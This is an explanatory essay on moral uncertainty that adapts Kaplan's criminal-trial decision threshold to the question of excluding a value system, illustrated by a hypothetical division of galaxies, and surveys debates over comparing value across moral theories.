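# Comparing Value Across Moral Theories and the Cost Ratio for Excluding a Value System

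## What is a cost ratio for excluding a value system?

The cost ratio for excluding a value system, r, is the cost of wrongful exclusion divided by the cost of wrongful inclusion. A value system is a set of aims whose holders claim a share of future resources. Wrongful exclusion denies any share to a value system that ought to have one, and wrongful inclusion gives a share to one that ought to have none. The ratio determines how sure a decision-maker must be that a value system ought to have no share before excluding it is the better choice. Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about what is right or good, rather than about matters of fact. Someone can know every relevant fact about a proposal and still not know whether to approve it, because they do not know which moral theory is correct. This problem is acute when the proposal is to exclude a value system. The ratio comes from the theory of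 criminal trials. The literature on moral uncertainty deals with choice in general and has no settled account of such a ratio, so applying its methods to exclusion means extending them.

### Dividing the galaxies

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) describes a hypothetical society in which most people hold common-sense ethical views and a minority are total utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of wellbeing. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes all the other reachable galaxies, each side gets a future close to the best it could have had. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) gives a numerical example of a similar case. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, animal welfarists want to end the suffering in them, and each side has an even chance of winning a fight for control of everything. Victory is worth 100 to either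 side and defeat is worth 0, so fighting is worth 50 in expectation. A compromise in which the ecologists give up the animals they care least about might be worth 60 to each side.

In these examples sharing seems to lose little value, and Forethought adds a reason to share widely: the fewer people hold power, the less likely it is that any of them holds the correct moral view. Sharing loses much more when one party wants something terrible. On many moral views bad things weigh more than good ones, and Forethought concludes that a small fraction of resources, spent on carrying out threats, could destroy most of the future's value. The same reasoning applies if a group wants the bad thing for its own sake. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that fanatics with even 1% of the accessible universe could cause suffering on an astronomical scale. Its main concern is extreme retributivism,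 which takes too far the belief that the suffering of wrongdoers is good in itself. In the essay's survey, between 11% and 25% of respondents, depending on the country, agreed that people should create hell if it did not exist, and confirmed in separate answers that some people deserve unbearable pain forever. The figures are based on 1,084 of 3,082 people from unrepresentative online samples, answering an abstract hypothetical, so they are poor evidence of what anyone would do, but they do suggest that some people hold this aim. The essay also warns against trying to disempower fanatics regardless of the consequences, since the attempt would itself risk conflict.

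A milder version is a better test case because a reasonable person can be unsure about it. Suppose several groups are dividing the reachable galaxies in advance, and one of them, the Retributivists, claims a tenth. They would use most of it for prosperous communities and the rest for prisons, where people guilty of grave wrongs would suffer punishments far longer and harsher than any court imposes today. The Retributivists regard this suffering as deserved and therefore good. A judge, who might be a person or an assembly, must grant or deny their claim. If the judge denies it, the other groups get the Retributivists' tenth.

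### From two errors to a threshold

Let p be the judge's credence (degree of belief, from 0 to 1) that the Retributivists' value system is abhorrent, meaning that it ought to have no share. This is a stronger claim than that the system is mistaken. A judge might be certain that the Retributivists are wrong about punishment and still think they are owed their tenth, just as people are owed a vote however they plan to use it.

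If the judge excludes the system, the decision is an error only if the system is acceptable, which has probability 1 − p. If the judge includes it, the decision is an error only if the system is abhorrent, which has probability p. The expected costs are therefore:

- exclusion: (1 − p) × cost of wrongful exclusion
- inclusion: p × cost of wrongful inclusion

Exclusion has the lower expected cost when

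p × cost of wrongful inclusion > (1 − p) × cost of wrongful exclusion.

Dividing both sides by the cost of wrongful inclusion turns the right-hand side into (1 − p) × r. So the condition is p > r − pr, or p(1 + r) > r, which gives the exclusion threshold:

p* = r / (1 + r).

Gamblers will recognise the version in odds. The judge should exclude when p/(1 − p), the odds that the system is abhorrent, exceeds r.

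| Cost ratio r | Which error is worse | Exclude when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Wrongful exclusion, ten times over | 10/11, about 91% |
| 1 | Neither | 1/2, or 50% |
| 0.1 | Wrongful inclusion, ten times over | 1/11, about 9% |

The formula comes from John Kaplan's 1968 article in the *Stanford Law Review* on how sure a jury should be before it convicts. Ligertwood (1976) sets out the derivation in *The Uncertainty of Proof*. Kaplan wrote Di for the disutility of convicting an innocent person and Dg for the disutility of acquitting a guilty one. He concluded that the jury should convict when the probability of guilt exceeds 1/(1 + Dg/Di). The two formulas are the same if exclusion replaces conviction and r replaces Di/Dg. The first row of the table corresponds to the jurist William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty persons to escape than for one innocent to suffer.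 The second corresponds to a British law reform committee's opinion that convicting the guilty is as much in the public interest as acquitting the innocent.

The third row is the hardest to accept. Ligertwood describes a man on trial for one burglary during a spate of them. If he committed them all, acquitting him would be a disaster, while convicting him wrongly might seem a small matter given his record and lack of family ties, so a jury that followed the formula could convict him on slight evidence. Courts do not allow this, because the criminal standard of proof stays fixed whatever the consequences. A judge of value systems has no such rule. With r at 0.1, a judge who is 88% confident that the Retributivists deserve their tenth must still refuse it. Some will see this as proper caution when the stakes are astronomical, others as proof that something is wrong with r.

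Jellema (2025), in *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory*, takes the second approach to a legal analogue, detaining people who might commit violent crimes. Jellema's first estimate of the costs implied detaining anyone with a 10% chance of offending. Jellema found this threshold far too low and revised the costs. This is a form of reflective equilibrium, in which one adjusts principles and particular judgments until they agree. It is a sensible check on careless estimates, but the more freely one revises r to fit the threshold one already favoured, the less one can learn from r about where the threshold should be.

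Asking people for the ratio directly does not work well either. In a study Jellema reports, Scurich and John asked former patients and psychiatrists about physical restraints in psychiatric hospitals. The median former patient judged one needless use of restraints to be as bad as 141 failures to use them when necessary, while the median psychiatrist judged one such failure to be as bad as seven needless uses. Under Kaplan's formula, the patients' ratio requires 99.3% confidence that restraints are necessary before using them, and the psychiatrists' ratio requires 12.5%. The two groups differed this much even though they were comparing familiar harms in a familiar institution.

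### What the ratio measures

*The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (DeKay, 1996) shows that a 91% threshold can lead to any ratio of actual errors, depending on how well juries tell the guilty from the innocent and on what share of defendants are guilty. The same holds for value systems, so r = 10 does not mean that the threshold will produce ten wrongful inclusions for each wrongful exclusion, even though Blackstone's maxim is phrased in numbers of people. For example, suppose a judge applies the 91% threshold to three invented batches of 100 systems each. The judge's credences are accurate, so 95 in every 100 systems rated 95% likely to be abhorrent are abhorrent.

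| Judge's credences that the systems are abhorrent | Expected wrongful exclusions | Expected wrongful inclusions |
|---|---|---|
| 50 systems at 95%, 50 at 5% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 50 systems at 95%, 50 at 80% | 2.5 | 40 |
| 90 systems at 95%, 10 at 5% | 4.5 | 0.5 |

In the last batch, wrongful exclusions outnumber wrongful inclusions by nine to one, even though the judge considers them ten times worse. The judge still chose correctly, because each choice had the lower expected cost. So r is a ratio of costs per error, not of error frequencies. A division of the galaxies may also happen only once, which would leave no frequencies to aim for.

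The word "cost" also needs care. A verdict has four possible outcomes, since each option can be right or wrong, and Kaplan's formula appears to use only two of them. Tribe (1971), in *Trial by Mathematics*, a long critique of the use of probability in court, explains in a note that Kaplan's disutilities are really differences. Each one measures how much worse the error is than the correct verdict would have been on the same facts. For exclusion this gives

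r = (value of rightly including − value of wrongly excluding) / (value of rightly excluding − value of wrongly including).

The two ways of counting can give different ratios. Jellema cites an example from the legal scholar Lillquist, who scores a correct acquittal at 0, a correct conviction at 1, a false acquittal at −1 and a false conviction at −10. Comparing the errors alone gives a ratio of 10, which suggests a threshold of 91%. But a false conviction is 10 points worse than a correct acquittal, and a false acquittal is 2 points worse than a correct conviction, so the true ratio is 5 and the threshold is 83%. Comparing the errors alone is safe when the two correct outcomes are about equally good and one measures both errors from that level.

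The correction matters for the Retributivists because the other groups would use their tenth of the galaxies if the judge excluded them. The loss from wrongful inclusion is therefore the suffering in the prisons plus the good the other groups would have done with those galaxies. The loss from wrongful exclusion is what the Retributivists would have achieved, plus the injustice of refusing them, minus the good the other groups do instead. A judge who forgets the other groups will overstate the loss from wrongful exclusion (the numerator), understate the loss from wrongful inclusion (the denominator), and set the threshold too high. If the numerator were negative, exclusion would be better whether or not the value system was acceptable, and there would be no threshold to find.

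Tribe's deeper objection was that the cost of an error depends partly on how one came to make it. On this view, convicting an innocent man whose guilt seemed barely more likely than not is worse than convicting one whose guilt seemed certain. If so, r varies with p, and Tribe thought there might then be no single threshold. DeKay answers the mathematical part of this objection. If both costs change linearly with p, the expected advantage of conviction is a quadratic in p that is negative at p = 0 and positive at p = 1, so it crosses zero exactly once in between. There is still a single threshold, but it is no longer r/(1 + r) for a constant r.

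Tribe also worried that jurors who hope the accused is guilty may let that hope distort both how they read the evidence and how much proof they require. Partly for this reason, he wanted lawmakers to set the standard of proof in advance. The worry is stronger here than in court because the groups judging the Retributivists stand to inherit their galaxies.

### Where the costs come from under moral uncertainty

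The judge in the galaxy case may know exactly what the Retributivists will do and still be unsure how to evaluate it. The judge has some credence in each of several moral theories, which are hypotheses about what is right or good. Suppose there are two. On the welfare theory, suffering is bad whoever undergoes it, and the judge should deny the Retributivists the tenth. On the desert theory, grave wrongdoers ought to suffer, and refusing the Retributivists is an injustice. The desert theory resembles the Retributivists' own creed, but the creed is part of what the judge is evaluating, while the theory is one of the standards the judge uses to evaluate it. The Retributivists may have no doubts about their creed even if the judge gives the desert theory a credence of only one in five.

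Choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for an option according to a moral theory. Those reasons can include duties and rights, not only welfare. Kaplan's disutilities are similarly broad. MIT OpenCourseWare's handout *Session 13: Kaplan, "Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process"* notes that they do not presuppose utilitarianism but do presuppose numerical values and comparisons between persons.

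The usual assumption is that a theory measures choiceworthiness on an interval scale, where the zero and the unit are arbitrary but ratios of differences have meaning, so a cost ratio has to be a ratio of differences. In Celsius, the standard example, it makes no sense to call 20 degrees twice as hot as 10, but the rise from 10 to 30 is twice the rise from 10 to 20. This is still true in Fahrenheit, where the three temperatures are 50, 68 and 86. Similarly, subtracting 10 from all four of Lillquist's numbers changes the false acquittal from −1 to −11 and the false conviction from −10 to −20. Their ratio is no longer close to one to ten, but the threshold stays at 83%. DeKay draws a comparison with the Kelvin scale, which has a true zero, and rates the chance of finding one for utility as "incredibly slim".

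The best-known rule for acting on several theories at once is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. For each option, you multiply its choiceworthiness on each theory by your credence in that theory and add up the results, then choose the option with the highest total. The example below uses invented scores.

| | Credence | Deny the tenth | Grant the tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare theory | 0.8 | 50 | 20 |
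| Desert theory | 0.2 | 30 | 90 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | | 46 | 34 |

The rule favours denial, and Kaplan's formula gives the same verdict. The cost of wrongful exclusion is 90 − 30 = 60, the loss if the desert theory is true. The cost of wrongful inclusion is 50 − 20 = 30, the loss if the welfare theory is true. So r is 2, the threshold is two-thirds, and the judge's credence of 0.8 that the system is abhorrent exceeds it. When there are two theories and they disagree about the verdict, the two procedures always agree because they are the same inequality rearranged. With more theories, p is the total credence in those that favour exclusion. The cost of wrongful exclusion is then the average loss across the theories that favour inclusion, weighted by credence, and the cost of wrongful inclusion is the same average across those that favour exclusion.

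The sum depends on the table's assumption that a point on the welfare theory is worth the same as a point on the desert theory, but neither theory implies this.

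## Why do the two errors fall on different scales?

A juror who follows Kaplan's formula doesn't have this problem, because the juror is unsure what the accused did but has one view of how good or bad each outcome would be. Multiplying all of those values by ten makes the costs of a false conviction and a false acquittal ten times larger, so their ratio stays the same. The choice of unit doesn't affect the ratio as long as both costs come from the same value function.

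The judge in the galaxy case needs two functions, d for the desert theory and w for the welfare theory. The loss from wrongful exclusion is d(grant) − d(deny), and the loss from wrongful inclusion is w(deny) − w(grant). The judge cannot use w for both, because the loss from wrongful exclusion would then be 20 − 50 = −30, which is a gain.

The argument that r is undefined runs as follows:

1. The cost of wrongful exclusion comes from theories on which the system is acceptable, and the cost of wrongful inclusion from theories on which it is abhorrent.
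2. Each theory determines its choiceworthiness function only up to the choice of a zero and a unit.
3. Nothing else determines how one theory's unit compares with another's.
4. A ratio between costs in unrelated units has no definite value, so r has none.

As MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) explain in *Moral Uncertainty*, the support for the second premise comes from gambles. Suppose the judge could also grant the tenth on condition that the Retributivists build no prisons, and the desert theory scores this at 50, between 30 for denial and 90 for the full grant. Because 50 is a third of the way from 30 to 90, the conditional grant is, on the desert theory, exactly as choiceworthy as a lottery with a one-third chance of the full grant and a two-thirds chance of denial. Multiplying the scores by ten gives 300, 500 and 900. The middle score is still a third of the way up, and the theory ranks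 every gamble as before. If the ranking of gambles is all there is to a theory's measure of strength, the two sets of numbers describe the same theory. Most of the dispute is about whether that condition holds, and so about the third premise.

### Rescaling the theories

Since each theory's zero and unit are arbitrary, anyone may replace d with a₁d + b₁ and w with a₂w + b₂, where a₁ and a₂ are positive. The cost of wrongful exclusion becomes

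[a₁d(grant) + b₁] − [a₁d(deny) + b₁] = a₁ × [d(grant) − d(deny)].

The b₁ terms cancel, and b₂ cancels from the other cost in the same way. The multipliers remain:

new r = (a₁/a₂) × old r.

We can get any positive ratio R by setting a₁/a₂ to R divided by the old r. With the invented scores, r was 2, and the judge had a credence of 0.8 that the system is abhorrent. The table below keeps the welfare theory's scores fixed and rescales the desert theory's.

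| Desert scores multiplied by | Deny and grant, on the desert theory | r | Exclude when p exceeds | Decision at p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/20 | 1.5 and 4.5 | 0.1 | 9% | Deny |
| 1 | 30 and 90 | 2 | 67% | Deny |
| 2 | 60 and 180 | 4 | 80% | Tie |
| 5 | 150 and 450 | 10 | 91% | Grant |

The moral theories and the judge's credences are the same in every row. Rescaling can change the size of a cost but not its sign, so r stays positive and the threshold stays between 0 and 1.

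An intertheoretic comparison is a claim about how a difference in value on one theory compares in size with a difference on another. MacAskill and colleagues call two theories unit-comparable when it makes sense to say that a difference on one is k times a difference on the other. Theories are level-comparable when it makes sense to say that an option is more choiceworthy on one theory than some option is on the other.

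The cost ratio needs only a shared unit, because the b terms cancel. For example, adding 1,000 to both desert scores raises the expected choiceworthiness of denying from 46 to 246 and of granting from 34 to 234, so denying still leads by 12. One shared level would not make up for the lack of a shared unit. Celsius and Fahrenheit have the same reading at −40, but a Celsius degree is 1.8 times as large as a Fahrenheit degree.

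With several theories on each side, the ratio of average losses becomes

r = (Σ cᵢaᵢLᵢ / Σ cᵢ) ÷ (Σ cⱼaⱼLⱼ / Σ cⱼ),

where i runs over the theories that favour inclusion and j over those that favour exclusion. For each theory, c is the judge's credence in it, L is the loss from the wrong decision on its own scale, and a converts that scale into a common unit. Multiplying every a by the same number changes nothing, so n theories need n − 1 exchange rates.

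Suppose the judge splits the 0.2 credence in the desert theory equally between it and a claims theory, on which every group has a right to a share regardless of how the group will use it. The loss from denial is 60 on the desert theory and 20 on the claims theory. With every a set to 1, the average loss is 40, r is 4/3 and the threshold is 57%. If the desert unit is ten times as large, the average is 310, r is about 10.3 and the threshold is 91%. Even a judge who knew exactly how the claims theory compared with the welfare theory couldn't calculate the numerator of r without a rate for the desert theory. The ratio now also depends on credences. With every a at 1 again, moving 0.05 of credence from the claims theory to the desert theory raises r from 4/3 to 5/3, although neither theory's loss has changed.

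### Uncertainty about facts

This problem doesn't arise if the judge is certain of the welfare theory and unsure only how the Retributivists will behave. Suppose that denying them the tenth scores 50 whatever they would have done with it. Granting it scores 20 if they build the prisons. If they lose interest in punishment, it scores 60, because they run prosperous communities better than the other groups do. Wrongful exclusion then costs 10 and wrongful inclusion costs 30, so r is 1/3 and the threshold is 25%. Rescaling the welfare theory multiplies both costs by the same number, so their ratio is well defined even if the judge estimates the costs badly.

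The obstacle also disappears when the verdict is not worse on any theory. MacAskill and colleagues describe a diner, Jane, who would enjoy foie gras and vegetarian risotto equally. She thinks animal welfare probably has no moral value but is not sure. The risotto is better on one view and worse on none, so no exchange rate could make the foie gras the better choice. Similarly, many believers in desert would say the Retributivists' punishments go far beyond what anyone deserves. If the prisons were wrong on the desert theory for this reason, and denial were better on balance, denial would be the better choice on both theories at every scale.

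Such agreement is fragile, however. Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, argues that nobody should be strictly certain that one option is at least as good as another. Even with a credence of only one in a million in a theory that favours the Retributivists, multiplying that theory's values by a large enough number changes which option has the higher expected value. Tarsney still considers arguments from agreement useful, because they approximate expected-value reasoning when dissent is very improbable. But the approximation is good only if the dissenting theory's scale is limited.

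Tarsney also shows that the line between moral and factual uncertainty is hard to draw. Whether a prisoner still deserves punishment after a thousand years may depend on whether he is still the person who did the wrong, which is a question about personal identity that no observation would settle. Yet a judge who was certain of the desert theory and unsure only about identity could score both errors with one function, so r would be defined. In one of Tarsney's cases, someone who believes that only pleasure and pain matter has 0.4 credence in a theory of mind on which certain beings feel pain. That person would naturally multiply those beings' possible suffering by 0.4, as they would if the doubt were about the beings' anatomy. The obstacle to defining r therefore depends on how many value functions the judge needs, not on whether the uncertainty is called moral or factual.

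### What choices reveal

A practical judge might try to work backwards, by watching what thoughtful people exclude and inferring r from that. Using the original scores, someone who maximises expected choiceworthiness denies the tenth when

(credence in welfare × welfare unit × 30) > (credence in desert × desert unit × 60).

A theory's credence and unit affect the vote only through their product. Suppose one assembly has credences of 0.8 in the welfare theory and 0.2 in the desert theory, and treats their units as equal. A second has a credence of 0.5 in each but treats the welfare unit as four times as large. In both, the welfare theory has four times the weight of the desert theory, so the assemblies vote the same way on this claim and every other, and an observer could not tell them apart by their votes. But r is 2 for the first assembly and 0.5 for the second, and their thresholds are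 67% and 33%.

The inference would work if the observer already knew their credences. Hedden's *Does MITE Make Right?* ("MITE" is short for "maximize intertheoretic expectation") describes Jacob Ross's proposal to explain intertheoretic comparisons in this way. In Ross's example, someone divides their credence between traditional morality and Peter Singer's view of animals. Saying that the choice between a veal cutlet and a veggie wrap matters a hundred times as much on Singer's view as on traditional morality means, among other things, that this person should order the wrap if and only if their credence in Singer's view exceeds 0.01.

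Hedden objects that this is circular if the aim is to work out what to do from one's credences alone. The circularity is especially direct for exclusion, because the judge wanted r to find the threshold and now needs the threshold to find r. Hedden does allow the more modest use of making one's judgments consistent. A judge who was sure that two-thirds was the right threshold for the Retributivists' claim could derive the exchange rate from it and apply that rate to a rival group that planned fewer prisons. But Hedden doubts that people have many reliable intuitions of this kind, except in extreme cases.

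### The case against comparison

Some philosophers think there is no exchange rate to find. Tarsney quotes an early version of the argument from James Hudson (1989). Someone has 0.6 credence that only pleasure is good and 0.4 that only self-realisation is. One act produces ten hedons (units of pleasure) and two "reals" (units of self-realisation), and another produces nine hedons and thirty reals. Giving up one hedon for twenty-eight reals seems worthwhile. Hudson replies that this person is certain there is no common measure, since each view treats one of the two goods as worthless. The judge's position is similar, because the welfare theory gives desert no weight. Hudson establishes that neither view contains an exchange rate between the two goods, but this alone does not show that the reasons the views give cannot differ in strength.

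Gracely (1996), in *On the noncomparability of judgments made by different ethical theories*, takes that step and calls such comparisons "intrinsically invalid". In a passage Tarsney quotes, Gracely argues that "terrible wrong" has meaning only within a system of ethics, because there is no scale of wrongness outside the systems. Gracely concludes that one should act on the most defensible system. With two theories, this means excluding whenever p exceeds one-half, regardless of the size of the losses. The threshold is the same when r is 1. With more theories, the rule can give odd results. A judge with 0.4 credence in one theory that favours inclusion, and 0.3 in each of two that favour exclusion, would include a system that is 60% likely to be abhorrent.

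John Broome, whom MacAskill and colleagues list among the sceptics, thinks comparisons are almost always impossible. His example is total and average utilitarianism, which Hedden illustrates with numbers. Suppose a policy would raise the population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness. If a unit of total happiness counts the same as a unit of average happiness, the gain on the total view is 12 billion times the loss on the average view. One should then adopt the policy unless one is more than 99.9999999916% confident in the average view, a conclusion Hedden calls crazy. Multiplying the average view's scores by a large number makes the result less extreme, but the total view will still prevail if the population increase is large enough, and Hedden finds no principled way to decide how large that increase should be. If two theories that care only about happiness are this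 hard to compare, the prospects for comparing welfare with desert look poor.

Tarsney distinguishes two objections that sceptics tend to conflate. Suppose someone is torn between Kantian and utilitarian ethics and could push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save several others. If the strength of reasons matters, there is some number of lives, perhaps 27.38, at which the two theories balance. Sceptics can ask how anyone would discover that number, and also what could make it the right one. Ross's method, if it worked, would answer only the first question. The judge faces both, since even a firm intuition that r is 2 would not explain why r is 2 rather than 3.

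The main reply is that people make such comparisons all the time. *Moral Uncertainty* gives the example of Laura, who used to think stealing from big corporations was mildly wrong and now thinks it outrageous. It seems equally sensible to say that killing animals is much worse if they have rights like ours than if they do not. If the rescaling argument ruled out all comparisons, these remarks would be meaningless. A sceptic could answer that Laura has only moved theft further down a ranked list of acts. MacAskill and colleagues respond that rank alone could not explain why it seems reasonable to avoid factory-farmed chicken when one thinks animals probably have no rights. That response will not persuade Gracely, who rejects this kind of caution. Still, the sceptics' own examples show at most that some theories cannot be compared, and the book concludes that comparisons are sometimes obvious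 and sometimes unclear or impossible.

The reply does not go far enough for the judge. Remarks like those about Laura and the animals compare the same act on two views that differ on a single question. The judge may agree that refusing the Retributivists is a much graver wrong if desert is real than if it is not. But to set r, the judge needs a number for how wrong refusing them is if desert is real, compared with how wrong allowing the prisons is if desert is an illusion.

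### Theories that only rank

Carr (2021), in *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*, calls the lack of a common unit the easy problem, although no proposed solution has become orthodox. The hard problem concerns theories that rank options without implying anything about how far apart they are. Suppose such a theory ranks denial worst, the conditional grant better and the full grant best. The scores 1, 2 and 3 represent this theory correctly, but so do 1, 2 and 100. The conditional grant avoids half the loss from denial on the first set of scores and about 1% on the second. The loss has no definite size, even relative to other losses on the same theory, so there is no number for a conversion factor to multiply. If the judge gives such a theory any credence, expected choiceworthiness is undefined.

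Carr doubts that a reasonable person would believe a theory that only ranks options. Such a theory could rank giving $5,000 to a malaria charity above giving $4,999, and both above bombing a school, but could not imply that the bombing is much worse than either gift. Carr thinks it more plausible that some theories have imprecise values, which are better represented by a range than by a single number, as Chile's latitude is.

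Even with a shared unit, imprecise theories can be hard to compare. Carr imagines two equally likely theories on a common scale, each with two acceptable ways of making its values precise. One way of pairing the precise versions gives two acts expected scores of either 4.5 and 1 or 0 and 2, so either act could be better. The other way gives either 2.5 and 1.5 or 2 and 1.5, so the first act is better in both cases. Neither theory determines which pairing is right. Allowing every pairing would avoid the choice, but Carr points out that it would also discard real connections between theories. If two theories agree completely about self-realisation and one also values happiness, making one precise should limit how the other can be made precise. So even if the judge found a common unit for welfare and desert, r could be a range if either theory was vague about how much the prisons matter. The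 width of that range could depend on which pairings the judge allowed.

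## Can the content of moral theories supply a common scale?

Moral theories rank options and gambles, but they also contain claims about what is valuable and why, and two theories can share some of those claims. If welfare has the same value on both, for example, it can serve as the unit for everything else. The argument that r is undefined leaves out these claims because it treats a theory as only a ranking.

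The content of moral theories best supplies a common scale when two theories assign value to welfare in the same way and differ only over whose welfare counts. MacAskill and colleagues compare a utilitarianism that counts only humans with one that counts all sentient creatures and gives an animal's life half the value of a human's. A world with 100 humans scores 100 on both. Adding 800 animals leaves the first score at 100 and raises the second to 500.

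MacAskill (2014), in *Normative Uncertainty*, uses the same kind of comparison to guide a choice. A doctor, Susan, has one vial of a drug for a human patient, Greg, and two sick chimpanzees. She thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare matters as much as a human's and that it does not matter at all. Curing Greg is worth 100 either way. Curing both chimpanzees is worth 200 or nothing. If she splits the drug, Greg recovers to 99% and the chimpanzees to 50% each, which is worth 199 or 99. Splitting has an expected value of 149, against 100 for either alternative, so she should split it. (MacAskill's own table enters 0 for curing Greg if chimpanzees matter, apparently a slip, but splitting wins on that figure too.)

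To see how this affects the exclusion of a value system, suppose a group called the Herders claims a tenth of the galaxies for prosperous human communities that would raise farm animals in misery.

| | Deny the Herders | Grant the Herders |
|---|---|---|
| Only humans count | 50 | 60 |
| All sentient creatures count | 50 | 10 |

The loss from wrongful exclusion is 10 and the loss from wrongful inclusion is 40, so r is 1/4 and the threshold is 20%. Multiplying the first row by five would raise r to 1.25, but it would also make human welfare five times as valuable on one theory as on the other, even though their accounts of human welfare are the same. The welfare and desert theories have less in common, because they differ on whether some suffering is bad at all.

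### Anchoring on shared rankings

Jacob Ross proposed using an anchor, separately from his attempt to infer comparisons from choices. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* describes this as finding two possibilities that are not in dispute between the theories and using the difference in value between them as the unit. Andrew Sepielli's early work added a test for when a difference is the same on both theories. Given three options, A, B and C, if the step in value from C to B has the same ratio to the step from B to A on both theories, then each step counts as equally large on both.

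Suppose a plague threatens two equally large settlements of innocent people. On both the welfare and desert theories, saving the second settlement adds as much value as saving the first, so the judge uses the rescue of one settlement as the common unit. If a rescue scores 10 points on both theories, the original table needs no rescaling and r is 2. If it scores 10 on the welfare theory and 2 on the desert theory, the judge should multiply the desert scores by five, which makes r 10.

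The test can give inconsistent results, because the same two theories can pass it in several cases and each case can set a different ratio between their units. MacAskill and colleagues show this with utilitarianism and prioritarianism, on which a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. They set the value of a life at its length in years for utilitarianism and at the square root of that length for prioritarianism. Annie and Betty are both 16, and each will live nine more years if someone saves her. On both theories, saving the second person adds as much value as saving the first. Each rescue adds 25 − 16 = 9 on the utilitarian view and √25 − √16 = 1 on the prioritarian view, so in this case one prioritarian unit equals nine utilitarian units.

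Suppose Annie and Betty are 64, again with nine years to gain. A rescue is still worth 9 to the utilitarian but √73 − √64, or about 0.54, to the prioritarian. One prioritarian unit now equals about 16.5 utilitarian units. (The book rounds 0.54 to 0.5 and gets 18.) Suppose also that these were the judge's two theories and prioritarianism favoured inclusion. An r of 2 on the first anchor would then become 3.7 on the second, and the threshold would rise from 67% to 79%. Sepielli later withdrew the proposal because of this inconsistency.

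With average and total utilitarianism, the choice of anchor can reverse the decision. Bostrom (2009) imagines an act that adds 5 units to total happiness and lowers the average by 2, as happens when a newcomer with 5 units joins a lone person with 9. Suppose a group wants its share of the galaxies so that it can add five billion people with 5 units each to five billion with 9 each. The average still falls by 2, but the total rises by 25 billion, so the total view favours granting the claim and the average view favours denying it.

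In a world with one inhabitant, an extra unit of happiness raises both the total and the average by 1. Anchoring the comparison there makes the two kinds of unit equal, so r is 12.5 billion and the judge should exclude the group only if practically certain of the average view. In a world of 10¹⁰⁰ people, an extra unit for one person raises the total by 1 and the average by 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Anchoring there makes one unit of average happiness equal to 10¹⁰⁰ units of total happiness, so r is about 10⁻⁹⁰ and almost any credence in the average view is enough to exclude the group. MacAskill and colleagues find it hard to see how anyone could choose a population size without being arbitrary.

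Sepielli also briefly suggested defining the unit by a standard example, as a metal cylinder once defined the kilogram. The difference in value between listening to music and killing for fun might be one unit on every theory. The book objects that this difference is not the same size for an egoist as for a utilitarian. The judge might instead use the torture of an innocent person as the standard example, since it is wrong on both the welfare theory and the desert theory. But on the desert theory the torture is bad because it is undeserved as well as painful, so there is no reason to assume it is equally bad on both.

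### Families of theories with common principles

In *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, Tarsney looks for shared content instead of matching ratios, and aims only to show that comparison is sometimes possible. In the main example, Clara is certain that pleasure has value but unsure whether beauty does. The theory on which both have value includes an exchange rate between them, so she can express beauty in units of pleasure. Because she is certain about the value of pleasure, that unit is the same on both theories. An option's expected value is then its pleasure, plus its beauty in units of pleasure multiplied by her credence that beauty has value.

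The judge can copy Clara if the desert theory is the welfare theory with something added. Suppose it values everyone's welfare exactly as the welfare theory does, the prisoners' included, and also holds that it is good for wrongdoers to get what they deserve. Granting the tenth costs 30 points of welfare. If the desert theory values the punishments at k times that cost, granting gains 30k − 30 on that theory, and

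r = (30k − 30) / 30 = k − 1.

When k is 3, r is 2, as in the original table. Here the ratio comes from k, which is part of the desert theory and which believers in desert can argue about. If k were below 1, denial would be better on both theories and there would be no threshold.

Many retributivists, however, think that deserved suffering is not bad at all, so the judge would have to anchor the comparison on the welfare of innocent people. If all 30 points are prisoners' suffering, granting then gains 30k on the desert theory, so r is k rather than k − 1. Tarsney discusses a similar problem in the case of Simone, who is unsure between utilitarianism and a view that gives people below some level of wellbeing twice the weight of everyone else. The two theories give equal weight to the interests of the better off if the extra weight comes from a further value such as fairness, and to the interests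 of the worse off if it comes from a limit on what better-off people can demand of others. If the extra weight has no explanation, the interests of the worse off count for between one and two times as much as they do on utilitarianism. Similarly, if a desert theory left open how bad deserved suffering is, r would be between 2 and 3 when k is 3, and the threshold would be between 67% and 75%. With a credence of 0.8 that the Retributivists' system is abhorrent, the judge could exclude it without settling how bad deserved suffering is.

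Other desert theories give welfare no value, so they share no component with the welfare theory that could set a common scale. A judge can still compare them with the welfare theory if she gives some credence to a mixed theory that values both welfare and desert. MacAskill and colleagues describe Abel, who is unsure whether pleasure, achievement or both have value, but knows how to weigh them if both do. They think it reasonable for Abel to use that rate to compare a theory that values only pleasure with one that values only achievement. Hudson had observed that neither of two such theories contains an exchange rate, but Abel takes the rate from a third theory that values both goods. MacAskill and colleagues also describe Beth, who is certain that pleasure and achievement would be incomparable even if both had value, so she has no such rate. A judge could easily be in Beth's position over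 welfare and desert.

Links between theories can also conflict. The book's example is someone who divides their credence equally among three theories. On the first, one unit of pleasure is worth one of knowledge. On the second, one unit of knowledge is worth one of beauty. On the third, one unit of beauty is worth two of pleasure. If each good had the same value on every theory that includes it, a unit of pleasure would be worth two units of pleasure. Tarsney avoids the contradiction by presuming equal value only when other things are equal. Someone with these credences would need a further belief to explain why pleasure is worth more on one theory than on another. MacAskill and colleagues object that this begs the question, because a sceptic denies that anyone needs beliefs about how theories compare.

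One of Tarsney's caveats is a bigger problem for the judge. Someone might think that a pleasure-only theory is right if value is objective, and that a broader theory is right if value depends on human attitudes. A unit of pleasure need not then matter equally under both theories. Similarly, a judge might believe in desert only on the assumption that people have an especially strong kind of free will, and might wonder whether welfare would have the same value if they did.

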